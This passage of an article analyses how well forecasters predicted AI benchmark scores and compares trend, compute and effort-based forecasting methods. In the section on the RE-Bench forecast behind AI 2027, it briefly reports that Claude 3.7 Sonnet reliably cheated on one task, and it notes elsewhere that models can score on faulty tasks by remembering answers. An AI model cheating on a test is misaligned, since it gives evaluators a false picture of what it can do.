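The median forecast was within a point or so on two benchmarks and predicted large gains on all five. The ranges were also about as reliable as they should have been, except on Cybench. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after its analysis came out, so the share of ranges for that benchmark may refer to the lower figure.)

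The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The median forecast was roughly 30 points below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out when the organisers combined the two groups.

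#### Guessing what companies will report

Many of the few dozen participants who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks, because such scores suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks, which invites scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. The median forecast was 20 points too low.

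Reluctance to publish is a form of low interest, but it matters less when the question is about the best published score, because one willing company with a strong model or one outside tester is enough. If five companies each had a 50% chance of withholding their scores and decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be about 3%.

The survey's starting score was also out of date, which is the usual problem with benchmarks that few people follow. Binksmith and colleagues told participants that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median participant expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct record gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

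#### Expecting companies to tune

On SWE-bench Verified, participants made the opposite error, and their median forecast was seven points too high. Some argued that progress would be fast because companies optimise their models for this benchmark and feature it in announcements. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise the score. Others expected newer reasoning models to suit the tasks, or pointed out that scores often rise quickly once models start to make progress on a benchmark.

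The participants were right about the tuning, but tuning can't raise an honest score above the benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI's later audit found enough faulty tasks to put that ceiling at roughly 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks explain the miss, because it estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty and because different models have together solved 87% of the benchmark. But models that remember the answers can also solve faulty tasks, so the 87% doesn't show how many tasks are sound.

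Some participants may also have based their forecasts on too high a starting score. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3 by taking the best of five attempts at each task, but the survey's rules allowed only one attempt. Under those rules, the record in December 2024 was 62%.

The same error appeared in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. This forecast and the survey's are not independent evidence, because people from the AI Futures Project helped run the survey and several of its staff took part.

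Forecasts based on the argument about effort were more accurate on OSWorld. Participants with high forecasts tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that more researcher time would solve. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. The result was well above the median forecast and about equal to the 72.4% that computer science students had scored. But a July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so scores from before and after it are hard to compare.

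These explanations come from a minority of participants, and nobody measured how much each argument moved the forecasts. Still, they suggest that "companies care about this" is too vague to turn into a numerical forecast. A forecaster also has to consider how far scores can still rise before they reach the ceiling, what counts as a valid attempt, and whether a company's reluctance would stop anyone from publishing a score.

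#### A result that depended on who ran the test

The forecast for RE-Bench was only 0.03 below the result, but that result is the least certain of the five. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. The final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

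Leaving out two tasks can also change the highest possible average score. The estimated maximum ranges from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another and averages 1.82 across all seven. For the remaining five tasks, that average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two the evaluators left out. The forecast of the published score was accurate, but the best model available at the end of 2025 may have been further ahead than any forecaster assumed.

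### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated their survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts until 25 January, and the organisers can resolve the questions only after the year ends. It reports that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore weak evidence about who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

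Early signs suggest that some forecasts for 2026 were too low. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions on 14 January. A month later, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts for METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. The groups disagreed much more about when the record would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster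 predicted 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, near the end of the survey period. As with o3 in the 2025 survey, early and late respondents had different results available to them. A survey that stays open for weeks should report the two groups separately, as AI Digest did, because a single median can hide how much one new model changes people's answers.

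## Extrapolating from past scores

A forecaster can also ignore the teams and extrapolate from past scores. This is a sensible starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes part of the 20-point miss on Cybench to people who didn't extrapolate the trend. But past scores resulted from research effort, so anyone who extrapolates from them is implicitly assuming something about future effort.

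### Fitting an S-curve

Most benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, so a straight line through them sooner or later gives an impossible score. Forecasters therefore often convert each score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ].

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, with no upper limit. Log-odds are also a more sensible measure of progress near the ceiling. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of a system's errors, while one from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them and is over six times as large in log-odds.

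If the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, the score follows a logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling (100% in the simplest case), k is the speed, and t₀ is the date of the bend, when the score is at half its ceiling and progress starts to slow. The main alternative is the Gompertz curve, s(t) = L · exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀))), which bends earlier, at 37% of the ceiling, and then approaches the ceiling more slowly. If a benchmark stands at 50% and is rising by 20 points a year, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% after 2.7 years and 99% after 5.7 years. A Gompertz curve with the same ceiling, score and slope takes 3.3 and 7.3 years.

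Past scores seldom show which curve is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits both curves and a straight line to the best scores on five language-model benchmarks up to 2025. It compares the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of less than about 2 means little.

| Benchmark | Data points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the best fit |
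|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | None (straight line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | None (straight line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the three shapes fit about equally well. On GPQA Diamond, an S-curve clearly fits better than a straight line, but the two S-curves are only 0.1 apart. The 104% ceiling on HumanEval is impossible, and the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH will eventually give impossible scores too. The 94% ceiling on MMLU is close to Lee's figure of 93% for the highest honest score, but MMLU scores had already levelled off, so there was little left to predict.

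#### Why early forecasts are so uncertain

The date of saturation is hardest to estimate when scores are low. Suppose a test has 50 problems, and the best system solves one, then two, then four of them at half-yearly intervals. A straight line in log-odds through the first and last results reaches 90% about 3.2 years after the last one. If the last system had solved three problems instead of four, the wait would be 4.3 years, so one problem moves the date by more than a year. If the results were instead 16, 25 and 34 problems, the line would reach 90% in just under a year, and one fewer problem solved in the last result would delay the date by only about six weeks.

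Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, used this kind of curve to forecast several benchmarks. It rescaled scores so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was a perfect score, then fitted an S-curve to the best scores over time. The curve depended only on the date, not on computing power or data. On these trends, AI would solve SWE-bench in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027 and FrontierMath as early as 2027.

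The FrontierMath forecast was slightly too late, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026. The SWE-bench forecast is harder to judge because a near-perfect score would partly reflect remembered answers to faulty tasks. RE-Bench has no known maximum. Epoch AI assumed 1.5, so the score of 1.13 from the end of 2025 is 75% of that maximum, but it is only 62% of the average estimated maximum of 1.82.

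Extrapolating a curve over time also assumes that effort will keep changing as it has so far. If spending on a benchmark doubled every year while scores rose, the fitted speed k includes the effect of that doubling, and the forecast assumes the doubling will continue.

### Scales without a ceiling

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, has no maximum, so a forecaster who extends the trend must decide whether to expect a plateau. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that an exponential curve closely fits the 12 frontier models it studied (R² of at least 0.96). It also warns that the early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential, which makes a plateau "essentially impossible to predict" before growth starts to level off.

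The reason is visible in the formula. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is approximately

s(t) ≈ (L · e^(−k·t₀)) · e^(kt),

so the data determine the growth rate k and the combined term in brackets, but not L and t₀ separately. If horizons double every seven months, a ceiling ten times as high with a bend 23 months later gives the same early curve.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models from METR's time-horizon data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, already past. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, which has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise this error. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, and squared errors in hours or minutes depend mostly on the few newest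 models. The paper presents its curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast.

Later results count against the curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it bends, so horizons could at most double from their level in June 2025. That level was below five hours, because Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours the following January. The ceiling was therefore below ten hours, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12. (The confidence interval for that estimate starts at five hours, so one result doesn't settle the matter.)

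Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly while new curves arrive and flattens after the last one bends. In their fit, basic ability bent in November 2024 and reasoning would bend in June 2026. On this view, an exponential forecast assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods in time to replace those that are running out.

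The growth rate is uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included, and that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The original paper's doubling time of seven months is equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year, but according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. A five-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 16 hours at the slower rate and 50 at the faster one. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, was 24 hours.

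The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a company can multiply it several times without spending much more overall. Some of the recent speed of growth may therefore come from a one-time shift in spending toward reinforcement learning.

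### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark often saturates before it has produced a long enough history to extrapolate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score(m, b) = σ( α(b) · (C(m) − D(b)) ),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns log-odds back into a score, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

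The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, would score 33% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and an α of 2. A model 0.55 units better would score 60%, and a model 1.1 units better would score 82%.

This is useful for neglected benchmarks, because it can estimate what current models would score on a benchmark even if nobody has tested them on it. However, the method needs some earlier results on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where almost every model still scored near zero. The method also assumes that each company gives the benchmark a typical amount of attention. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, probably because of what the company worked on.

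They tested the method by extending the trend visible at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date because it was the worst case for their method, so a small miss is a fairly good result. Their data also show progress speeding up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the procedure that found this acceleration also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

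### The size of the next record

Instead of fitting a curve to dates, Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, modelled the records themselves. They started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has much longer histories than any AI benchmark. Their data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, taken from Papers with Code up to November 2021. (As Ott and colleagues found, that site missed most records, so some of these improvements probably combine several smaller ones.)

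The regression for AI benchmarks is

ln(Δₜ) = α + β · ln(t) + ε,

where Δₜ is the size of the t-th improvement in log-odds and ε is random variation. The constant α can differ between benchmarks. The estimate of β was −0.573, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46. Since 10^(−0.573) is about 0.27, the tenth improvement is typically 27% as large as the first.

For example, the median fifth improvement on an average benchmark is about 0.085 in log-odds, which would raise a score of 70% to 71.7%. But random variation is large, and the 95% range for the new score is 70.2% to 82.5%.

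Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on the last recorded improvement of each of 254 benchmarks, which they had left out of the fit. The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. On a measure that gives large misses more weight, the errors were 16.9% and 24.0%. This is a clear gain over a weak baseline, since a forecast of no change was always wrong for benchmarks that all improved again. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, and the data were not enough to determine which version was better.

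They also estimated from the spread of ε that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones comes at most about once in 50 records. This roughly agrees with the actual errors, about 2% of which were a factor of seven or more. The model gives every benchmark the same chance of such a jump at a given point in its history. If Christiano is right that jumps happen mostly in neglected fields, the true chance is higher on a benchmark that few teams have tried and lower on one that many have tried.

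### When the next record comes

The record-size model counts records instead of years, so research interest affects its forecasts through how often teams set records. Suppose an average benchmark stands at 70% before its first improvement. With improvements of average size (somewhat larger than the median, because a few are very large), the score passes 90% at the seventh. That takes less than two years if teams set four records a year, and 14 years if they set one every two years. The regression is the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to get the rate of records from another source.

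For speedrunning, Erdil and Sevilla also modelled this rate. For each category, they used only its own history to fit the logarithm of the gap between records to the number of records so far. If the gaps were growing, they simulated future gaps from this trend; otherwise they drew them at random from past gaps. Combined with the size model, this gave an average error of 3.17% eight weeks ahead, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. They did not build a timing model for AI benchmarks, which have far fewer records. Even for speedrunning, the method assumes players will keep trying about as hard as before.

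Records don't arrive as they would if every attempt were a random draw from the same range of outcomes. In that case, beating a record in the best 10% of outcomes would take about ten attempts. The new record would be around the best 5%, so beating it would take about 20. Counting the first attempt as a record, 100 attempts would produce about 5.2 records on average, and 1,000 would produce about 7.5. If teams made attempts at a constant rate, the time between records would therefore grow exponentially.

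The actual gaps between records, in speedrunning and in machine learning, were roughly constant or grew slowly. Either people made more and more attempts, or their attempts got better. Erdil and Sevilla point out that you can fit any history of records by freely adjusting both the rate of attempts and the range of outcomes. To distinguish the effect of interest from that of difficulty, a forecaster therefore needs a count of attempts as well as the dates and sizes of records.

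They did try a formula in which progress depends on the effort spent, much as in the knowledge production function. It could explain why improvements shrink quickly at first, if new games attract far more effort than they need. But it fitted the speedrunning data poorly, and they doubted that it was the right explanation.

### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded that AI benchmarks were far from saturation. If β is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that the error rate never falls below some positive level. At the benchmarks' value of −0.573, improvements shrink slowly enough for the error rate to keep falling towards zero. Speedrunning was close to the dividing line, at about −0.93. Erdil and Sevilla still expected most benchmarks to have some error that no system could remove, which would eventually slow progress, but they saw no sign of a slowdown in data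 up to 2021.

They were right that a lot of progress remained, but AI systems made much of it within a few years on benchmarks including MMLU and FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks now saturate within years or even months. Leaked answers are probably not the main reason benchmarks saturate so quickly, because Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets did not systematically reduce saturation after controlling for the benchmark's age.

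After companies began to run every new general-purpose model on the same few tests, records arrived much faster. The exponent could not have predicted this speed, because it only describes how improvements shrink from one record to the next.

### Predicting scores from computing power

Forecasters can also extrapolate scores using the computing power that went into training a model, instead of the date. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated to models with ten times as much training compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied language tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. Averaging over many tasks smooths out their separate jumps and plateaus, so a forecast for one narrow benchmark, such as a game, should have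 a much wider range than a forecast for a broad exam.

Epoch AI later reported that differences in training compute accounted for 45% of the variation (R²) in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The fit is better when developers scale up one design and change little else. However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that researchers often have only three to five models from the same family, and that predictions from them hold only for that family's way of scaling.

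Scores on GPQA recently rose by about 14% for every tenfold increase in training compute. Compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If compute only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years, and the same gain in scores would take more than twice as long unless training methods improved faster.

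Better methods raise capability about as much as growth in compute does. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would raise capability by 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant. Growth in compute explains the other 0.25 of the 0.55 units a year. The split is very uncertain, because their estimates of this yearly fall ranged from a factor of 1 (no fall) to a factor of 50.

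Compute directly measures one kind of effort, but only effort on AI in general. It doesn't show whether a company has trained its model on similar tasks, built a harness for a game or run the test at all. In 2016, for example, AlphaStar's training compute would have been useless for forecasting StarCraft II, because no laboratory had yet decided to use it.

### When effort shifts

| Method | What moves the forecast forward | Assumption about effort |
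|---|---|---|
| S-curve on one benchmark | Calendar time | Effort on the benchmark keeps changing as it has so far |
| One scale for many benchmarks | Calendar time | General models keep improving at the same pace, and this benchmark gets typical attention |
| Record-size model | Number of records | Teams keep setting records, at a rate the forecaster must supply |
| Training compute | Computing power | Spending keeps growing, and developers use it much as before |

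The first version of ARC-AGI shows how large the resulting errors can be. A straight line in log-odds through the best contest scores of 2020 (20%) and June 2024 (34%) reaches 85% in about 2037. A line through the June 2024 score and the best score of November 2024 (55.5%), five months into the prize contest, reaches 85% in the summer of 2025. General-purpose models had passed 90% by July 2026.

A forecaster in June 2024 who extended the long trend would have been wrong by more than a decade, because the score history contained no sign of the prize or of reasoning models. The later trend was more accurate, but it was based on only two scores, five months apart.

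Extrapolation can also be too optimistic when a team stops working on a benchmark. A forecaster who extended AlphaStar's progress in 2019 would have expected an agent to beat the best StarCraft II professionals soon, but DeepMind turned to other problems.

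## Forecasting with effort as a separate input

Trend methods rely on an unstated assumption about future effort. A forecaster can make it explicit by splitting the forecast of the solution date into three estimates: when the task becomes feasible, when someone capable seriously attempts it, and when someone measures and reports the result.

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016, and AlphaStar first beat a professional player on 12 December 2018. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that DeepMind kept this match and a second one a week later secret until 24 January 2019. The attempt therefore took about two years, and the result became public six weeks later. Nobody knows how much earlier a well-funded laboratory could have started and still succeeded.

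### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a game is feasible for AI is 50% by the end of year 1, 75% by the end of year 2 and 90% by the end of year 3. The chance that it first becomes feasible in each of those years is 50%, 25% and 15%. In each year after it becomes feasible, a team makes a serious attempt with probability a. Any such attempt succeeds, and the team reports the result at once.

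If the game becomes feasible in year 1, there are two years left for an attempt, and the chance that one comes is 1 − (1 − a)². If it becomes feasible in year 2, there is one year left, and if it becomes feasible in year 3, there is none. So

P(solved by the end of year 3) = 0.50 × [1 − (1 − a)²] + 0.25 × a.

For a neglected game with a = 20%, this is 0.50 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.05 = 23%. For an equally difficult but popular game with a = 80%, it is 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.48 + 0.20 = 68%.

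The input that matters most is different for the two games:

| Change to the example | Neglected game | Popular game |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 23% | 68% |
| Attempt rate 10 points higher | 33% | 72% |
| Chance of feasibility 10 points higher by the end of years 1 and 2 | 27% | 78% |
| Certainly feasible by the end of year 1 | 36% | 96% |
| Half of the attempts fail | 12% | 42% |
| A quarter of solutions reported a year late | 20% | 61% |

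For the neglected game, a forecaster should spend most of the time finding out who might try, since even certainty that the game is feasible by the end of year 1 raises the chance only to 36%. For the popular game, studying the difficulty is more useful because someone will probably try soon.

In the same example, three years without a solution lowers the chance that the neglected game is feasible only from 90% to 87% (0.67 / 0.77), compared with a fall from 90% to 69% (0.22 / 0.32) for the popular game.

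### Brundage's Atari and StarCraft forecasts

Miles Brundage was an early advocate of including effort in forecasts. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), he suggested measuring effort in research years adjusted for quality, or using funding as a stand-in, as researchers had done for clean energy. He also proposed tracking several "states of the art" for each task, since a score on an ordinary computer means something different from the same score on a huge cluster.

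Brundage's own forecasts for 2017 relied mostly on trends and judgment, and he scored them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He had given an 80% chance that the best median Atari score would end the year between 300% and 500% of the human baseline and, within that range, a 60% chance that it would be above 400%. He had also given a 60% chance that the best mean score would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. All three forecasts came true, with Ape-X reaching a median of 434%.

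But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. Among systems with resources similar to those of 2016, the best median score Brundage knew of was 223%. Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari benchmark, helped him judge the forecasts and warned that such comparisons partly measure "the availability of resources to AI researchers."

Brundage's Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. (The score is 0.21 without a minor forecast that he had decided not to count but included in his calculation.) If the three Atari forecasts had required the same computing power as before, they would have been wrong and his score would have been 0.30. Whether his record is better than guessing therefore depends on how one treats a change in effort.

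Brundage's forecasts did worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on the "hotness" of a field. For example, he gave a 70% chance of an impressive result in transfer learning (applying skills from one task to another), and none came. He concluded that hotness was a poor signal because people often work on problems that are difficult as well as timely. In the worked example's terms, a hot field has a high attempt rate, but its problems may still be infeasible.

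He made two forecasts about StarCraft. One gave a 60% chance that a bot using deep learning would finish in the top three of an annual contest in 2017, but the best such bot came fourth. The other gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional player by the end of 2018, partly because he expected more hardware and researcher effort. His review came too early to score the second forecast. An AI did win such a match by the deadline, but the result was not public until later, so whether the forecast was right depends on which date counts.

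After AlphaGo first beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, Brundage had made a clearer case for adjusting trends to account for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program, and the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage argued that forecasters should have expected faster progress than the trend set by small teams implied. He also reported that game-AI experts had agreed about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

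### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used effort more formally to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, divides past work into "trials", each of which could have produced AGI, and lowers the chance of success after every failure. With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is

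m / (1/f + n + m − 1),

where f is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If a trial is a calendar year, f is 1/300 and the field began in 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16 / (300 + 64 + 15) = 4%.

Davidson then defined trials by effort instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He estimated that this total grows by 11% a year for AI, which gives about 10.5 trials a year, compared with 4.2 at the American research average of 4.3%. The faster growth raises the estimate for 2036 to 8%. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop any one system, which gives an estimate of 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and other settings he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

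The forecast can't be scored until 2036, but one input already looks too low. Davidson's conservative scenario assumes that by 2036 the largest training run costs $100 million and computing is 100 times cheaper, which would allow about 2,200 times as much computing power as GPT-3 used in 2020. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the low end of the range Epoch AI reported, they would reach this level in about five and a half years instead of 16. Effort can therefore be as hard to forecast as progress. The choice of f is also a judgment. With calendar years as trials, an f of 1/1,000 gives 1.5% and an f of 1/100 gives 9%.

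The same formula works for a benchmark if each serious attempt counts as a trial. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and in ten years teams have made 60 failed attempts on one benchmark and three on another. If the popular benchmark gets six more attempts next year, its chance of being solved that year is 6 / (10 + 60 + 5) = 8%. The neglected benchmark has about a 30% chance of getting an attempt next year, and that attempt would succeed with probability 1 / (10 + 3). Its chance of being solved is therefore about 2%, but it would be 6 / (10 + 3 + 5) = 33% if it got six attempts. Counting calendar years instead of attempts would give both benchmarks the same chance.

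### The RE-Bench forecast behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* relied partly on a forecast of when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems in the AI Digest survey. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they estimated was about the level of the best human experts. They excluded two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

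Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best scores over time. Nobody knew the ceiling, so they assumed it was about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the saturation date by about half a year. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Their 80% confidence intervals for the date were wider, running from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

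Like other trend forecasts, the curve had no term for effort on the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic considered effort in a later step, when they estimated how much AI tools would speed up AI research in general.

The best reported score at the end of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13, well short of saturation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists results from METR's runs, marked only as success or failure. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 35% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. These rates can't be converted into scores on the original scale, but they suggest that a better model than the record holder already existed, as Epoch AI suspected.

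Other forecasters expected saturation later than the curve implied. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) was 31 March 2027, though only 13 people had answered. To settle either forecast, someone has to run strong models under the right time limit and publish the scores, so a forecast of published results should allow for a delay in doing this.

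### Estimating the chance of an attempt

The best starting point for forecasting effort is how often serious attempts have been made before. Davidson's formula also works here if each year is a trial and an attempt counts as a success. For example, apparently no large laboratory has attempted Angry Birds in the 14 years since its contest began. With an initial guess of 20% a year, the chance of an attempt next year is 1 / (5 + 14), or about 5%.

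The forecaster can then adjust this rate for recent signs of interest. Suppose a new prize appeared before 40% of the attempts on similar benchmarks, but in only 10% of the years that were not followed by an attempt. A new prize would then multiply the odds of an attempt by four, raising a 5% chance to about 17%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has collected the real ones. Signs also overlap, so a forecaster who adjusts once for a prize and again for the entrants it attracted counts the same interest twice.

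| Sign | When it suggests an attempt is likely | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory announcements | A rich laboratory names the task or releases tools for it | The laboratory may stop early, as DeepMind did with StarCraft II |
| Prizes | The prize is certain to be paid and covers the cost of trying | Large companies may not need the money or accept the rules |
| Entrant counts | More teams beat the organisers' sample program each year | Of 483 registered entrants in the NetHack contest, only 28 did |
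| Mentions in model releases | Several competing companies report the score | Companies can drop a test because it is saturated |
| Cost per run | A small group can afford to test every new model | Cheap runs may involve no real effort to improve the score |
| Ease of access | The test is open, fast and easy to connect to a model | Researchers may have easy access and still not be interested |

Announcements are probably the most informative sign of future effort, because they come from the people who will do the work. Korzekwa surveyed friends and colleagues after AlphaStar's matches and found that, on average, the result came less than a year earlier than they had expected. He thinks some of them had probably shortened their forecasts in 2016, when they learned DeepMind was working on StarCraft II.

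Forecasts for the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* were similarly close. The median forecast from 258 people was August 2019, about six months after the announcement of such a defeat.

Early research papers can also help forecasters. In January 2015, Brundage predicted that DeepMind would make big progress on Go, because some of its researchers had co-written a promising paper on the game. He also expected DeepMind to move on from Atari to much newer games by 2016, but it kept working on Atari. Inside knowledge of a team's effort was more useful to him. He correctly backed a Florida research institute in a DARPA robotics contest after seeing its preparations as an intern.

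For general-purpose models, the forecaster should estimate separate rates for routine runs and serious attempts. If a test costs a few dollars and evaluators already run it on every new model, the chance that someone tries it each year is close to 100%, and the forecast depends almost entirely on difficulty. For a game that needs special software or months of training, a routine run may be poor evidence of what a determined team could achieve. Even routine runs can be rare if they are expensive, as they are for FrontierMath Erdős.

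### When progress attracts interest

The worked example keeps the attempt rate fixed, but teams respond to each other's results. Suppose the neglected game has a 20% chance of an attempt in the first year after it becomes feasible and an 80% chance in the second, because promising partial results have appeared by then. The chance of a solution by the end of year 3 becomes

0.50 × [1 − 0.80 × 0.20] + 0.25 × 0.20 = 47%,

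about twice the original 23%. A forecaster who uses only the past attempt rate will therefore be too pessimistic about a game that is about to attract attention.

In computer Go, for example, neural networks made the game more tractable and also gave large companies a reason to work on it. Brundage reported that Facebook's program had improved by two to three amateur ranks within a few months, around the time DeepMind was developing AlphaGo. Both programs used neural networks.

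This feedback probably depends on the scoring rule. If a benchmark gives partial credit, other teams can see that a method is working before it solves the whole task. If only a complete solution counts, the score may stay at zero and attract nobody.

Progress can also reduce interest. After AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, beating the best professionals under fair conditions would have brought DeepMind less publicity than its first victory had. When a system is close to the final target, a forecaster should lower the estimated attempt rate if the team would gain little from the last step.

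### Wording the question

"When will AI beat the best players at this game?" does not tell the forecaster whether to allow for a lack of interest. The 2016 expert survey told people to ignore it, and the 2019 survey did not. It is better to ask about each part separately:

| What the question is about | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Will a team publish evidence by the end of 2029 that its AI won at least half of 20 games against top-ten players? |
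| Interest | Will a team spend at least $5 million on an AI for this game by the end of 2029? |
| Feasibility | If a team spends that much, will its AI reach the target within 12 months? |

If nobody spends the money, the feasibility question has no answer and its organisers should cancel it. The answers may also overstate the chance that an average attempt succeeds, since teams tend to choose tasks they expect to solve and may hide their failures. Paying a capable team to attempt the task would remove some of this bias, but it would be expensive.

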